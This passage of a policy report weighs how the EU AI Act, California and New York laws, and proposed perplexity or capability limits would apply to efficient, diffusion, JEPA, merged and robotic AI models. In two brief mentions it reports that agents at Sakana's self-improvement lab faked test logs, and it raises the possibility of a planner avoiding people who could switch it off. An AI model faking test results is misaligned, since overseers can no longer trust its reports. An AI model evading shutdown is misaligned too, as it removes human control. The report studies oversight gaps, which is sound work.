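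Merging exposes the same problem more sharply. Sakana's evolutionary search tested about 1,000 merged models on 1,069 problems each. If every answer had 300 tokens, the search took

1,000 × 1,069 × 300 × 2 × 7 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is about 7,000 times below the lower limit, yet the merged model beat its best source by 22 points. Counting all the earlier training would be fairer, as long as a shared base model is counted only once. Suppose three developers fine-tune a base model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and each adds 10²⁴. Each fine-tuned model totals 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, but a merger of all three totals 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

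| Product | Training compute | General-purpose in the EU? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | About 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Mercury 3 | Undisclosed | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| Atlas | Undisclosed | Probably, if it accepts text | Very unlikely |
| Fugu | Small addition to other models | Unclear | Some models in the pool may be |
| AMI Labs' world models | Undisclosed | Not while in research; unclear afterwards | Unknown |

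Sakana faces lighter rules in its home country, Japan, whose AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no compute thresholds or fines. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI built only for military use, so it would not apply to Sakana Defense's work on drones even if the company sold in Europe.

### California, New York and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, sets a higher threshold. It applies to a foundation model whose training used "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. LFM3's training used less than 1/400 of that. The law has no language or image requirement. The model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks, and a large JEPA might meet this definition more easily than the Commission's.

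Developers above this threshold must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

World Labs passes the revenue test because AMD owns it, but Atlas is far too small to pass the compute test. AMI Labs has almost no revenue, but it raised $1.03 billion and could afford the roughly $140 million that 10²⁶ operations would cost at the prices above. It could therefore train a model above the compute threshold without having to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

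The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Neither AMD nor any of the five labs is among the six. Nvidia has invested in both AMI Labs and Inception, but its promise covers only its own work.

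### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of the computing power used to train it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction error per token. With an error of 2, it is about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Laboratories would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor them well enough.

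On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea of limiting how much smarter than people AI can get. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Altman as hoping the idea would further the goals of the White House Accord.

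Perplexity suits Liquid AI's models because they predict one token at a time. But companies divide text into tokens differently, which can make comparisons misleading. For example, suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage. One divides it into 250 tokens with an average error of 2, and the other into 200 tokens with an average error of 2.5. They predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score.

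Diffusion models have a harder problem, because their usual loss is only an upper bound on the true error. In the earlier example, a diffusion model could produce a sentence in two orders, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. If the whole sentence counts as one unit, the true perplexity is 1/0.125 = 8, but the bound gives 10. If a rule barred any perplexity below 9, Inception could report 10 and comply even though the model's true perplexity was below the limit. Better scoring methods narrow the gap. Prediction error can mislead even when the scoring is sound. Sahoo and colleagues found that a diffusion model with a worse error did better at school mathematics.

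Perplexity is undefined for a JEPA because calculating it requires a probability for what came next, and a JEPA gives only a predicted list of numbers and its distance from the right one. Engineers could assume a bell curve around the prediction, but the result would depend on the scale of the network's representation. Halving every number in a representation of 192 numbers, the size LeWorldModel uses, would change the logarithm of the probability density by 192 × 0.69 ≈ 133 without the model learning anything. LeJEPA's regulariser fixes the scale, but a JEPA can still lower its error by leaving out whatever is hard to predict.

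Fugu has no perplexity of its own either. Capping each model in its pool would not cap what they achieve together.

The proposal has weaknesses even for ordinary language models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures on December 4 and called the measure an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it ignores reinforcement learning. As an example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap worth about a year and a half of recent progress on Epoch AI's index. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones. A cap might therefore slow progress by half at most.

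Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show that a developer could cheat a perplexity limit with a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on normal text but might be extremely capable. They also identify a possible loophole in training on masked prediction instead of next-token prediction, which is how LLaDA's developers ordinarily train their model. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would favour it much more if it also kept laboratories from storing up better training methods. A binding limit on perplexity could make designs that perplexity can't measure more attractive to investors.

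### Capability tests and robot safety law

Large laboratories also promise in their risk frameworks to test for dangerous abilities, but those tests mostly assume that the model produces text. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulated series of steps, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups measures how much the model helps.

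A JEPA planner can't advise anyone, so it would score zero. But a robot it controls might carry out laboratory steps for a person who doesn't know how to do them, so testers could adapt the test by giving the novices the robot. For a world generator, testers could check whether people get better at breaking into a real building by practising in a replica made from a few photographs. Tests of hacking ability have no obvious equivalent for a model that can't type commands.

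Product law fills part of the gap because it applies to the machine regardless of the network inside. The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for such products until August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), partly because technical standards were late. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from January 20, 2027, and the international standard ISO 10218 covers industrial robot safety.

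These rules suit a robot with a known job, such as stacking pallets. An inspector can measure how quickly it stops when a person steps in front of it. The rules suit a general planner less well, because nobody can list in advance everything its buyers will ask it to do. They also don't cover whether the planner might avoid people who could switch it off.

### What the labs have published

None of the five labs appears to have published a framework like those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which set out the dangerous abilities that would make a company stop training or delay a release. None of them was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025, though AMI Labs did not exist yet.

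The labs have published other material. Liquid AI refers readers to LFM3's model cards for details of performance and speed. Sakana has a technical report on Fugu and has promised verifiable safeguards for its self-improvement work. World Labs' report on Atlas covers its design and test results. These documents help customers and researchers, but reporting how well a model works does not replace testing it for potential harm.

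The lack of a full safety framework is defensible for LFM3 or Atlas. It is harder to defend for Sakana's self-improvement lab, whose agents have already faked test logs, and for AMI Labs if it gets close to building the machines LeCun describes.

### Weak models and efficient ones

The case for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. Thresholds also spare small companies from required tests that would do little for safety. Liquid AI's LFM3, for example, fails most hard command-line tasks, so testing it for catastrophic risks would cost the company money and improve safety little.

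The case against compute thresholds is that, as Epoch AI describes, better software keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, less than twice what LFM3 took. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains depend on scale, which suggests that efficiency improves more slowly than this for small models.

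Still, LFM3 scores 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA in 2023, after training that outsiders estimate took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 100 times as many as LFM3's. LFM3 stores far fewer facts, and one test doesn't show that it is the better model.

The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that matches the leaders of three years ago is meant to drop out of that category. That makes sense for risks that come from a model being ahead of everyone's defences, but much less sense for help with a biological weapon, which is as dangerous from an old model as from a new one.

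Lawmakers have allowed for changes to these rules. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when necessary, although the compute threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the text as of July 27, 2026. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the definitions in the state's law need to change. Lowering the compute threshold would bring efficient models under the rules, but also many harmless ones.

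A threshold based on capability would be more accurate. Regulators could apply the heavier duties to any model that scores above a certain level on a broad index, however little compute it used. But a model has no score until it is trained, and an index built from language and software tests could not score a robot planner, so physical tasks would need their own index.

Rules could instead be based on the developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee a company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. All three measurements would work for any kind of model, and the first two address what Sakana's self-improvement laboratory is trying to do. A rule triggered by research spending would also cover AMI Labs before it had revenue or a product,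 unlike California's revenue test. It would miss a company as small as Inception, so catching a breakthrough made on a small budget would still require a capability test.
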